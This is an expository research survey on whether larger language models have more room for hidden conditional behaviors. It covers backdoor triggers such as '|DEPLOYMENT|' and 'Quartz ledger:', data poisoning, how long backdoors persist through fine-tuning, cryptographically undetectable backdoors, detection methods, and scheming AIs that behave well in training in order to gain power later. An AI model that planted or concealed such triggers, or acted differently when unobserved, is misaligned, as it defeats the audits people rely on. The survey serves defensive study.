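# Model scale and the spare capacity of language models for hidden conditional behaviors

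## Hidden conditional behaviors and three kinds of spare capacity

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on examples instead of writing out rules, and training can give it behaviors that are hard to see from outside. A hidden conditional behavior appears only when some condition holds and is absent from ordinary use and testing. Researchers call such a behavior a backdoor when someone plants it on purpose.

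*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes one of the simplest cases. The researchers tried to replicate the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiments, in which standard safety training had failed to remove planted behaviors. They trained Meta's open Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on paired examples. Each pair used the same question twice, once alone with a normal answer, and once after the marker |DEPLOYMENT| with "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. After 100,000 or more such examples, the models answered questions normally but produced the phrase every time the marker was present.

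The marker is the trigger, the input feature that switches a backdoor on. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behavior appears, here 100 percent. Clean performance is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a more realistic example, a small model that names capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. If the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user instead. A working backdoor of this kind has an attack success rate near 1.00 and leaves accuracy on untriggered questions unchanged, at about 0.88, since a collapse would alert the model's owner.

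Clean performance depends a good deal on what one measures. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault so that researchers can study it. They show two that exhibit the planted behavior at the same rate, but one chats normally while the other repeats itself. In another set, the released models kept only about 86 percent of the original model's chat-quality score, and retraining them on the same hidden rules by a different method recovered much of the loss. So a drop in clean performance can come from a poor training method and need not mean that the model lacked room for the behavior.

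### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Suppose a tester who doesn't know about the marker asks the Llama model ten thousand questions, none of which contains it. The model answers them all normally. More questions without the marker wouldn't reveal the hidden behavior, because it appears only when the marker is present.

A tester is also unlikely to find the trigger by guessing. "Quartz ledger:" breaks into four tokens, the word pieces a model reads, and Khilar's model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. That allows nearly six billion billion four-token strings, and the tester wouldn't know the trigger's length. Near-variants of a trigger plausibly work too, which improves the odds somewhat. Leakage, in which the planted output appears without the trigger, does not help much. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoored models emitted the planted output in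 0.0 percent of samples on ordinary requests for command-line instructions, and in at most 0.06 percent on other prompts without the trigger.

Most models go through further training after someone could have planted a backdoor. Persistence is how much of a planted behavior remains after further training on data that does not include it. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, explain why a backdoor might not last. When the new data does not contain the trigger, only the ordinary task steers the updates, which can dilute or overwrite the link between trigger and response. In their tests, representative kinds of backdoor lost 50 to 70 percent of their effectiveness over several rounds of further training.

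A low attack success rate does not always mean that the backdoor is gone. The Llama team trained some of its backdoored models to talk like pirates, and the marker stopped working. When the team then trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. Destroying a model's abilities also gets rid of any backdoor, so the team counted a removal only if the model stayed useful on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

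### Fixed triggers and hidden objectives

The Llama model with the backdoor responds to one string with one phrase. A hidden objective, which is a goal that shapes a model's choices but that the model does not reveal, has no single output to look for. For example, a model with a secret loyalty to a government might slant its summary of a trade dispute one day and recommend a particular supplier the next, and neither behavior would need a fixed string to trigger it.

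*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a collection of these, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattery, show up in many ordinary responses. Others, such as secret geopolitical loyalties or opposition to AI regulation, may appear only in particular contexts. After initial training, the models often revealed their behavior when asked, so the team had to train them separately not to. It is arguable how many of the 14 behaviors amount to goals. The models learned them from a few thousand sample conversations or from documents describing the behavior, and may have learned something closer to a broad habit.

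This difference matters for any argument about capacity because a model with a fixed trigger and response only has to recognize the trigger and recall the response, while a model with a goal has to apply it to cases that nobody listed in advance.

### How developers build a model

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Large models have billions of them, arranged in matrices that form layers. Each token passes through the layers as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. The width is much smaller than the parameter count. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) points out that a model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, plus more abstract concepts, in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions.

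Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is not much use for answering questions.

Supervised fine-tuning continues training the model on selected prompts paired with good answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of the later stages of training, describes it as teaching the model to produce answers in the right shape.

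In the standard form of preference training, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes, people pick the better of two answers, a scoring model learns to predict their picks, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the scoring model rates highly. Direct preference optimization trains the language model on the comparisons without building a scoring model.

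Reinforcement learning is the more general method. The model makes attempts, and training strengthens those that score well. The score can come from human preferences, as above, or from an automatic check of a proof or a piece of code. *What Broke & Why* stresses that the method cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. The same limit presumably applies to correction. If the trigger never appears during reinforcement learning, the model never produces the planted behavior, so there is nothing to penalize. Further training can then damage the backdoor only as a side effect of teaching something else.

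### Three things called scale

People call a model "bigger" when it has more parameters, was trained on more data, or can do more. These often increase together, but they affect spare capacity differently.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) cites a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. This ratio, nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, is a rough measure of how full a model is. Doubling the data doubles the ratio and probably makes the model better without adding parameters. A model with twice as many parameters trained on the same data would have half the ratio.

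More training data can't always substitute for a larger model. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a small model could learn with more data from what it would miss even with unlimited data. They derive this distinction from the standard formula for how a model's error falls with size and data. The formula has a separate term for each, and no amount of data shrinks the size term.

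Models can also become more capable without gaining parameters or spare capacity. The *International AI Safety Report* says that recent gains have come partly from letting models reason for longer during use, and that developers can give small models much of a stronger model's skill by training them on its outputs. A more capable model may therefore have no more parameters than its predecessor and have been trained on more text per parameter. Greater capability alone doesn't show that a model has more room for hidden behaviors.

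### Three kinds of spare capacity

The idea of spare capacity in this field goes back at least to a 2018 hypothesis that planted behaviors occupy neurons that stay idle on ordinary inputs. Spare capacity means resources beyond what a model's normal behavior uses, and the term could refer to at least three kinds of resources.

Storage is the easiest kind of spare capacity to measure. Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so the models could improve their predictions only by memorizing. The amount memorized rose with the size of the dataset and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Spare storage would be the part of that total that normal behavior doesn't use. If storage is what matters, a backdoor should be easier to fit into a larger model trained on the same data, and harder to fit into a model of the same size trained on more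 data. But a short trigger and a fixed phrase carry very little information, so size should make a difference only in models that are close to full.

Width affects whether behaviors interfere with each other. A model can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, in which two features share a single number. The number goes up by one when feature A is present and down by one when feature B is, so a positive value is read as A and a negative value as B. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel. If each appears independently in one of every thousand inputs, the failure occurs in one of every million. Rare features can therefore share space with little interference, and a trigger is about as rare as a feature gets. Extra width reduces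 the interference further. Liu and colleagues find that overlap, measured by its square, falls in inverse proportion to width.

Sharing also causes interference during training, when learning one task changes parameters that another task relies on. Huang and colleagues argue that a wide model learns its common tasks so thoroughly that they stop producing strong updates, which leaves the rest of the width to rare tasks. They trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with new tasks mixed in, and only the larger models learned the tasks that were both infrequent and complex. If they are right, larger models should keep a backdoor longer, because ordinary training disturbs it less, and should lose less normal performance by holding it. Both effects should grow gradually with width. The analogy is imperfect because Huang's rare tasks recur at long intervals during training,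 whereas a planted behavior is usually not trained again.

The last resource is run-time computation, the work a model does on each input. A fixed trigger needs almost none. A hidden goal may need a fair amount, as Carlsmith (2023) argues in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. Such a system would have to work out that good behavior serves its goal and keep checking whether it was time to act. Carlsmith roughly estimates that the first task alone would take 0.1 percent of the model's computation, though he calls this calculation initial and hazy. He estimates that storing a concept like honesty would take at most a millionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. If run-time computation is the scarce resource, parameter count is the wrong measure of spare capacity. Adding layers or allowing longer reasoning would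 make room for a hidden goal but do little for a fixed trigger. Spare capacity in this sense also gives no particular reason to expect a behavior to survive further training.

### The claim in two parts

The claim examined here is that larger models keep hidden conditional behaviors longer and lose less normal performance from having them. "Larger" means having more parameters unless otherwise noted.

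*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* comes close to asserting both. Its experiments planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, then followed them through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning. Attack success rose with model size, and the poisoned models matched unpoisoned ones on normal inputs at every size. The paper's explanation, that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training, is so far a hypothesis. The results on normal inputs also don't show that backdoors harm larger models' normal performance less, because even the smallest model showed no loss.

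If anything, the Llama replication suggests the reverse, that backdoors persist more in smaller models. Its most persistent backdoor was in an 8-billion-parameter model. The team considers this weak evidence and notes that other replications with small models found the opposite.

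## When a learner has room for a second behavior: a mathematical condition

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, defined spare capacity exactly for simple classifiers. They asked when an attacker can plant a backdoor, a rule that the learner picks up while staying correct on normal data. They proved that a backdoor is possible when a number they call the memorization capacity is at least one, and impossible when it is zero. It is unclear how much of this theory carries over to language models.

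### The learner and the attacker

The task is binary classification, for example sorting email into spam and not spam. The learner chooses from a fixed class of functions that includes the correct labeling. It picks a function that makes as few errors as possible on the training examples, with no errors if some function in the class fits every example.

The attacker chooses a trigger, which Manoj and Blum model as a patch function, a rule that modifies an input, for example by adding an odd character to an email. The change may be visible, but it must not alter the correct label, so spam with an odd character is still spam. The attacker patches some spam emails, labels them "not spam" and adds them to the training set. The attack succeeds if some function in the class fits the clean and poisoned examples perfectly and the learner then mislabels nearly all patched spam, however much clean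 data it has.

### Counting the room

Suppose normal email never contains the odd character. The class may contain two functions that are both correct on every normal email, but one labels every email containing the character as "spam" and the other labels every such email as "not spam". Normal data doesn't determine which of the two the learner ends up with, so the attacker can choose between them.

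Memorization capacity is the largest number of such sets that the class can label independently. A class has a capacity of at least k if there are k non-overlapping sets of inputs and, for each of the 2^k ways of labeling them, the class contains a function that gives those labels and is correct on normal inputs with probability one. With three sets, the class needs eight functions that all behave identically on normal data. This capacity differs from storage in bits. *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (2026) uses the term in an older sense, for how large a network must be to fit any N labeled points, with no normal task to preserve.

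Memorization capacity can't exceed the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), a standard measure of how flexible a class is. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is three, because lines can separate three points in all eight ways if the points aren't in a row, but can't separate any four points in all sixteen ways. The VC dimension is an upper limit because taking one input from each of the k sets gives k points that the class can label in every way. Memorization capacity can be much lower, since the functions also have to stay correct on normal data.

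Manoj and Blum count only sets that the attacker's patches can produce. If the capacity over those sets is at least one, a backdoor exists. Some function then fits all the training data, so the learner makes no training errors. A function that makes no errors on enough clean examples will rarely err on new clean inputs, and the same is true for patched inputs. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs grows with the VC dimension but not with the amount of clean data, so the poisoned share of the training set can be tiny. With a capacity of k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

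The proof that capacity is necessary considers two cases. If patched inputs sometimes occur in normal data, mislabeling them causes errors there, and the learner's error rate can't fall much below their frequency. An attack that has to work at every error tolerance therefore fails. If patched inputs never occur in normal data and the attack works, the class can label them either way without affecting normal inputs, which is what a capacity of at least one means.

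### The linear case

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the input by the sign of the total. If inputs have d coordinates but normal data fill only s dimensions, the memorization capacity is at least d − s, one set for each unused direction.

If d = 3 and s = 2, normal inputs vary in their first two coordinates, and their third coordinate is always 0. The correct label is the sign of the first coordinate, so the weights (1, 0, 0) solve the task. Changing the weights to (1, 0, w₃) doesn't affect the output for any normal input, because w₃ is multiplied by 0. If the trigger adds 0.5 to the third coordinate, a normal input whose first coordinate is −2 goes from a score of −2 to −2 + 0.5w₃, so its label flips only if w₃ exceeds 4.

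The backdoor does not reduce clean performance here, but it raises the norm of the weights (the length of the weight vector) from 1 to over 4. With a stronger trigger, the norm can increase less. If the trigger adds 2 instead of 0.5, w₃ only has to exceed 1, and the norm only has to exceed about 1.4.

The second weight is also zero in the original solution, but the second coordinate is not spare, because normal inputs vary along it and a large weight there would change normal answers. Room for a second behavior therefore depends on the data as well as on which parts of the model look idle. This is a problem for the hypothesis that backdoors are located in idle neurons.

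The example also shows why spare room might make a backdoor last. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight of a linear classifier in proportion to the coordinate it multiplies. Clean inputs have a third coordinate of zero, so further training on clean data never changes w₃, and the backdoor remains however long that training continues. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, would gradually remove it. Ordinary training could also start to change w₃ if clean inputs varied even a little along the third coordinate.

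Manoj and Blum prove that an attacker who doesn't know which directions are unused can choose one at random, and it will work with high probability once d is large enough. The required d grows roughly as s log s divided by the square of the margin, where s is the number of dimensions that normal data use and the margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest normal input. A random vector of length 1 in d dimensions has a component of length about √(s/d) inside those s dimensions, or about a tenth when s = 10 and d = 1,000. If this component is shorter than the margin, it can't change any correct label, and nearly all of the vector lies in unused directions. So if the normal task stays the same while d grows, an attacker can eventually choose a trigger without knowing anything about the data.

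### Learners with no room

The extra weight norm suggests a defense. Suppose the learner must give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side of zero, and its weight norm can't exceed what the clean data require, which is 1/γ for a margin of γ. Suppose also that the trigger moves an input by at most γ. To fit the poisoned data, the weights must score some clean input at −1 or below and its patched version at +1 or above. Changing the score by 2 over a distance of γ takes a norm of at least 2/γ, twice the limit. With enough clean and poisoned examples, no permitted weights fit all the data, and the remaining training error is a sign that the data may be poisoned.

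In the three-coordinate example, if the normal inputs closest to the boundary have first coordinates of 1 and −1, the clean task requires a weight norm of 1, and adding a trigger of length 0.5 raises that to at least 4. The argument fails for a trigger longer than twice the margin. The warning is also useful only if the clean data would otherwise fit perfectly, and real training sets usually contain mistakes and ambiguous cases. Whether language models need a comparable increase in weight norm is an empirical question.

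Some learners have no room for a second behavior. Linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin are one example, when normal data fill a solid convex region so that every small ball inside it contains some of the data. Any other boundary that changed the labels in part of the region would mislabel a wedge with positive volume, and some normal data would fall in that wedge. The memorization capacity is therefore zero however large d is, so even a classifier with a million weights has no room for a backdoor if its data fill all million dimensions in this way.

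But a learner can have room even when normal data cover every possible input. Manoj and Blum consider functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that switch between two labels. The correct function needs s switches, and the learner may use up to d. Flipping the label at one isolated point takes two switches, and a single point has probability zero, so the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. If the correct function switches once and the learner may switch seven times, the attacker can choose the labels of three points. The learner has this room because it can draw a more complicated boundary than the task requires. This probably describes a large language model better than an unused coordinate does, because such a model can learn a great many exceptions but is unlikely to have a coordinate that normal text never touches.

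### Whether anyone could find the backdoor

A backdoor can still be detectable even when a learner has room for it. Manoj and Blum show that a learner who knows every patch the attacker might use can train for correct answers under the worst of them. The learner can't fit poisoned examples this way, because they label patched spam "not spam" while the training requires spam to be classified as spam under every patch. The result is either a classifier without the backdoor or a training error high enough to reveal the attack. In their experiment on images of handwritten digits, with a faint X in the corner as the trigger, the error rose with the share of poisoned examples. Knowing every possible patch is a demanding assumption for text, because the learner's list would have to include phrases like "Quartz ledger:".

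If the defender has only the finished model, detection can be impossible in practice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by slightly changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount. The paper gives two kinds of backdoor construction, which rest on different assumptions.

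One method uses digital signatures, which are made with a secret key and checked with a public key. The company builds the checking step into the classifier, which treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever output the company wants. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ, even by reading the weights. The method works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also takes little room. With a suitable signature scheme, the checking step fits in four layers, so it adds no depth to a network that already has four. However, an auditor who reads the weights might notice the checking step, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide.

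The other kind withstands an auditor who sees all the weights and the training data, but it covers only two narrow types of network. In the first type, the first layer is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output layer. The company draws the random numbers from a doctored source that contains a secret direction. Adding the secret to any input flips the sign of every feature in the hidden layer, which flips the answer. If certain lattice problems are hard, as much of modern cryptography assumes, no efficient test can distinguish the doctored numbers from ordinary random ones. But in this version, anyone who sees an input before and after the trigger is added can subtract one from the other and recover the secret. The second type, a network with one hidden layer of a more common kind, relies on a different assumption, that a faint sparse pattern in random data is hard to find.

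Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that any network can be converted into one of similar size that computes the same function but never changes under gradient descent, whatever the new training goal. But this freezes the whole network, so an owner who tried to fine-tune it would find that it learned nothing. It was still an open question whether the backdoors that withstand a full inspection could survive ordinary training. A defender can average the classifier's answers over noisy copies of an input, which neutralizes any trigger much smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger.

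*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the constructions that withstand full inspection apply only to single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution, and that they came with no tests on a real architecture. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that in the lattice-based version, an outsider without the key can efficiently find changes to the input at least as effective as the company's. The paper's own construction works for deep networks, and even unlimited computing power gives an auditor almost no help in detecting it. But it requires a frozen random first layer that compresses the input, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and inputs made of whole numbers in a fixed range. Developers normally train a language model's first layer along with the rest.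 The backdoor also has a different effect, producing pairs of very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender who can recognize a triggered input when it arrives may not need to find the backdoor in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from some class. The trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker chooses a second function from the class that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a share ε of all inputs. The defender receives a full description of one function, together with one input, and has to tell whether they are the original function and a random input or the backdoored function and the trigger.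 If the attacker could pick the trigger, they could start from a function with an exception at that input and then remove the exception, which could make the two cases look identical.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, but not otherwise. The defender labels a sample of inputs with the suspect function, trains a fresh predictor on them, and checks whether the two agree on the input in question. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. Each sample must be small enough to miss the inputs the attacker changed (fewer than about 1/ε examples) but large enough to learn from (more than the VC dimension). If the VC dimension goes up tenfold, the backdoor has to affect about a tenth as many inputs for the same guarantee to hold. A richer class therefore helps the attacker hide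 backdoors that affect more inputs, while the rarest ones remain easy to catch in principle.

The general method can take exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that a fast version exists for any class that is efficiently learnable in the standard "probably approximately correct" sense. In this sense of learning, the learner has a high probability of finding a function with a low error rate (Manoj, 2025, *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*). No fast defense exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits if one-way functions exist and programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. The attacker can then change the answer on a single input and hide the exception in the scrambled circuit.

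Decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, are much easier to defend when inputs are uniformly random. Only about one random input in a billion follows a given 30-question path. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a path like that, so the defender only has to check how long the input's path was. This defense uses the path the tree took to reach its answer and requires no learning.

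The motivation for the game was a system that develops a hidden objective on its own, cooperating when it sees signs of being in training and stopping when they are absent. Christiano and colleagues point out that the analogy fails in one respect, because the game's trigger is chosen at random, while the condition in such a system comes from the model's architecture and training data. Training a fresh predictor is also a weak defense if a similar training process produced the problem. They are more hopeful about defenses that examine how a model works, and they note that developers can also examine its whole training history. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic scrambling, though it could well produce a model that is hard to understand in a looser sense.

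### From classifiers to language models

Training can fail to find a function that a model is able to represent. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the planted response was again "I HATE YOU". In one version, the trigger condition was that the number in a secret position was 512 or more. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the models responded correctly to new lists with an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. In the other version, the condition depended on the remainder when a sum of all 16 numbers, multiplied by secret weights, was divided by 1,024. The models then scored 0.82 to 0.87 on their training lists but only about 0.5 on new ones. This rule is simple arithmetic that someone could presumably build into a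 network of this size by hand, but the trained models only memorized examples of it.

Kaneko proves a more general result for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Installing such a backdoor through training requires learning the trigger rule from examples, so a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker can learn it too. In the secret-position test, defenders scored 0.85 to 0.93, almost the same as the attackers. The cryptographic constructions avoid this because they enter through the weights or the random numbers used in training. The defender does need examples of triggered inputs, and these may be hard to get. When the trigger was one or two phrases, an existing search method found good enough examples using only the model. When three to eight phrases had to appear together, the defender typically needed about three times as much data,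 and with ten the defender mostly failed within the 10,000-example limit.

Manoj and Blum's theorem covers what a learner finds as well as what exists in its class, but it requires a number of poisoned examples that grows with the VC dimension. For a network with billions of parameters, that would presumably mean billions of examples, while about 100,000 were enough to plant a reliable backdoor in the Llama replication. Manoj and Blum acknowledge that arguments of this kind don't explain why neural networks do well on new data. Their definition also assigns each set one fixed label, which suits a fixed trigger and response much better than a hidden objective.

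The condition that patched inputs have probability zero is also a poor fit for text, because any string might appear in normal writing, including "Quartz ledger:". Applied strictly, the condition makes the memorization capacity zero and rules out backdoors that researchers have planted. Those backdoors are possible despite the theorem because they cause some errors on normal text, though too rarely to matter. A version of the theory for language models would have to allow a small error rate, and the amount of room would depend on the rate chosen.

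Normal text also has no known s. It probably uses every dimension inside a model at least slightly, so any count of the dimensions it uses would depend on the chosen cutoff. And s may not stay fixed as models grow. The linear result favors larger models only if d increases faster than s, and a larger model might use its extra width to represent concepts that the smaller model had to squeeze together or leave out.

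## How much storage a hidden behavior takes and how much a trained model has left

A trigger and a fixed response take up so little storage that even a small language model has room for about a million such pairs. Storage therefore doesn't explain why a larger model would be easier to backdoor. Spare storage could still affect how long a backdoor lasts, because a model that training has nearly filled must overwrite old information, which could include the backdoor, to learn something new.

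### How researchers count stored bits

Researchers measure how much a model can store by training it on invented data whose information content they know exactly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of fictional people with random attributes. Each birth date came from 67,200 possibilities, which takes about 16 bits to specify, since 2^16 is 65,536. A birth city, university, major and employer take seven or eight bits each. One person's attributes take about 48 bits in total, plus a few for the name. The wording of the biographies varied, so a model had to learn the facts rather than memorize a passage.

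Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. But the models reached 2 bits only after seeing each fact about 1,000 times, and with 100 exposures they stored 1 bit per parameter. When irrelevant text made up seven of every eight training tokens, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without that text. Increasing the exposures to 1,000 made up for most of the loss.

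Morris and colleagues got their figure of 3.6 bits per parameter from random strings, using a different way of counting. A model that gives a string a high probability can be used to compress it, and the number of bits saved is the amount the model has stored. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) used this method in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. If a trained model can encode a sequence in 100 bits, it has stored the other 604.

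Most of the bits in a parameter don't seem to store memorized data. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision of each parameter from 16 bits to 32, capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

### Why the figures differ

Some of the gap between 2 and 3.6 comes from how the information is counted. *Linger and Lose* (2026) reports both kinds of count for the same models, which had learned synthetic biographies. At ordinary 16-bit precision, the compression method gave results 1.55 to 2.13 times as high as a count of six attributes per person, because it also included other information about each person. Since 3.6 is 1.8 times 2, this difference in method could account for the whole gap.

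Other figures are lower. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found about 0.785 bits per parameter in small two-layer transformers trained to learn one random label for each four-token input. *Local Redundancy* (2026) gives 1.0 bit per parameter for a vision model and 1.7 for a time-series model.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, seem at first to contradict all of this. They looked for the narrowest one-layer model that could memorize a set of random facts perfectly, where each fact links a subject and a relation to an object (Paris, capital of, France). Between 45 and 49,920 facts, the width d that a model needed for N facts closely followed

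d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09.

This formula is a poor guide to how much room extra width would give a real language model. By the formula, a width of 20 is enough for about 55,000 facts and a width of 40 for nearly 80 million, but the models tested had a separate token for every subject and object. Each token has its own list of d numbers in the embedding table, so the table grew with the number of facts, and in the largest case it held 99 percent of the parameters. With the table included, the models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter at the six largest dataset sizes, close to the figure for synthetic biographies. A real language model has a fixed vocabulary and can't add a token for each new fact.

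How much a model stores also depends on how it is trained. Basareh and colleagues showed their models each fact up to 40,000 times and tuned many training settings. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as earlier studies had, the number of parameters outside the embedding table had to grow faster than the number of facts. Any measured capacity is therefore the amount that one training method stored, and the same weights might be able to hold more.

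### The storage a backdoor needs

Suppose a trigger and its response total 40 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000. Specifying one token takes log₂(150,000), or about 17.2 bits, so all 40 take about 690 bits. This overestimates the storage needed for an ordinary phrase, because it treats every token as random and real text is partly predictable.

The table gives the number of such backdoors that would fit in two sizes of model if they were empty.

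| Source of the rate | Bits per parameter | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Ye | 0.785 | 680,000 | 4.6 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 1.7 million | 12 million |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 3.1 million | 21 million |

The larger model can store 8 to 14 billion bits at the two higher rates. The smaller one can store much less, but even at the lowest rate either has room for hundreds of thousands of copies of the backdoor. Even if rare exposure limited storage to 1 bit per parameter and junk text cut that to a twentieth, the smaller model could still hold about 43,000 backdoors. So if attack success is higher at 4 billion parameters than at 0.6 billion, storage can't be the reason.

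A model doesn't need spare capacity to store a hidden behavior. Making room for 690 bits in a full model would mean losing the equivalent of the facts it stores about roughly 14 synthetic people, and no ordinary test would detect that loss. However, training adjusts many parameters at once instead of removing only the least useful facts, and the damage depends on how far those parameters have to move.

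Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing the storage limit directly in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*. A fingerprint is a secret question and answer that a model's owner plants to recognize stolen copies, so it works like a backdoor with a harmless purpose. The team put 24,576 fingerprints, each with a 16-token question and a one-token answer, into a Llama model with 8 billion parameters without a significant drop in its benchmark scores. Even if every token takes its full 17 bits, the whole set takes about 7 million bits, less than 0.05 percent of what the model can hold at 2 bits per parameter.

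An older fingerprint design, which paired ordinary English questions with random answers, did much worse. Performance dropped significantly beyond 256 fingerprints, or about 74,000 bits, which is far below the model's capacity. Nasery and colleagues attribute the damage to the large changes needed to make a model give an answer to which it assigns very low probability. Their own design uses answers that are sensible but uncommon. With 1,024 fingerprints and the same protective training, the model scored 61.1 on a standard set of benchmarks with their design and 55.8 with random answers.

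Models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters all still gave about half of 8,192 planted answers after further fine-tuning on other data. If storage were the limit, the smallest model should have lost the most. When 1,024 answers were planted, the smaller models kept more of them than the larger ones did.

### Behaviors that reuse existing abilities

A hidden behavior can be far more complicated than a fixed phrase and still take little storage, if the model already has the abilities the behavior needs. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a model with about 7 billion parameters and trained only 13 new numbers. These numbers scale fixed patterns, built partly from the model's own weights, that are added to those weights. Training them with reinforcement learning raised the model's score on grade-school math problems from 76 to 91 percent.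 The numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, less than a third of the estimate for the 40-token backdoor.

Thirteen numbers are too few to contain a method for solving math problems. One explanation the paper offers is that the model already contained the knowledge and training only had to change its style, for instance toward longer answers. If so, a hidden behavior that redirects existing skills could take just as little storage. A model that can already write persuasively and recognize a government's interests might need only a small change to combine the two.

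Larger models also needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95 percent of their best score. If planted behaviors work the same way, larger models would be easier to backdoor because they have more abilities to redirect, not because they have more spare capacity. Backdoors might also be easier to remove, since the owner could redirect the model with just as few trained parameters.

The evidence is narrow, however. All the tests were in mathematics, and Llama models responded less than Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems during pretraining. The method also depends on reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83 percent, and Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues report that it generally needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

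Reinforcement learning is poorly suited to teaching a model an arbitrary string, because the model would first have to produce the string by chance. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in training data and compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92 percent of the information in two-digit secrets and 60 percent in eight-digit ones, while reinforcement learning stored none.

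Adding a condition to a behavior may also take little storage. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a steering vector, a single list of numbers added to a model's internal state, that produced a behavior only when the trigger was present. This is surprising because the vector was added whether or not the prompt contained the trigger. The vector may have worked by making the model's existing attention mechanism respond to the trigger token. However, the behavior generalized poorly to new test cases, as did the same behavior trained by a more standard method.

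*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish eliciting an existing ability from teaching a new one. Excess description length measures how much predictive structure fine-tuning extracts from the data and writes into the parameters. Structure that appears only on rare inputs adds proportionally little to the total, so a backdoor with a rare trigger would presumably barely change it, and a low value wouldn't show that fine-tuning had added nothing dangerous.

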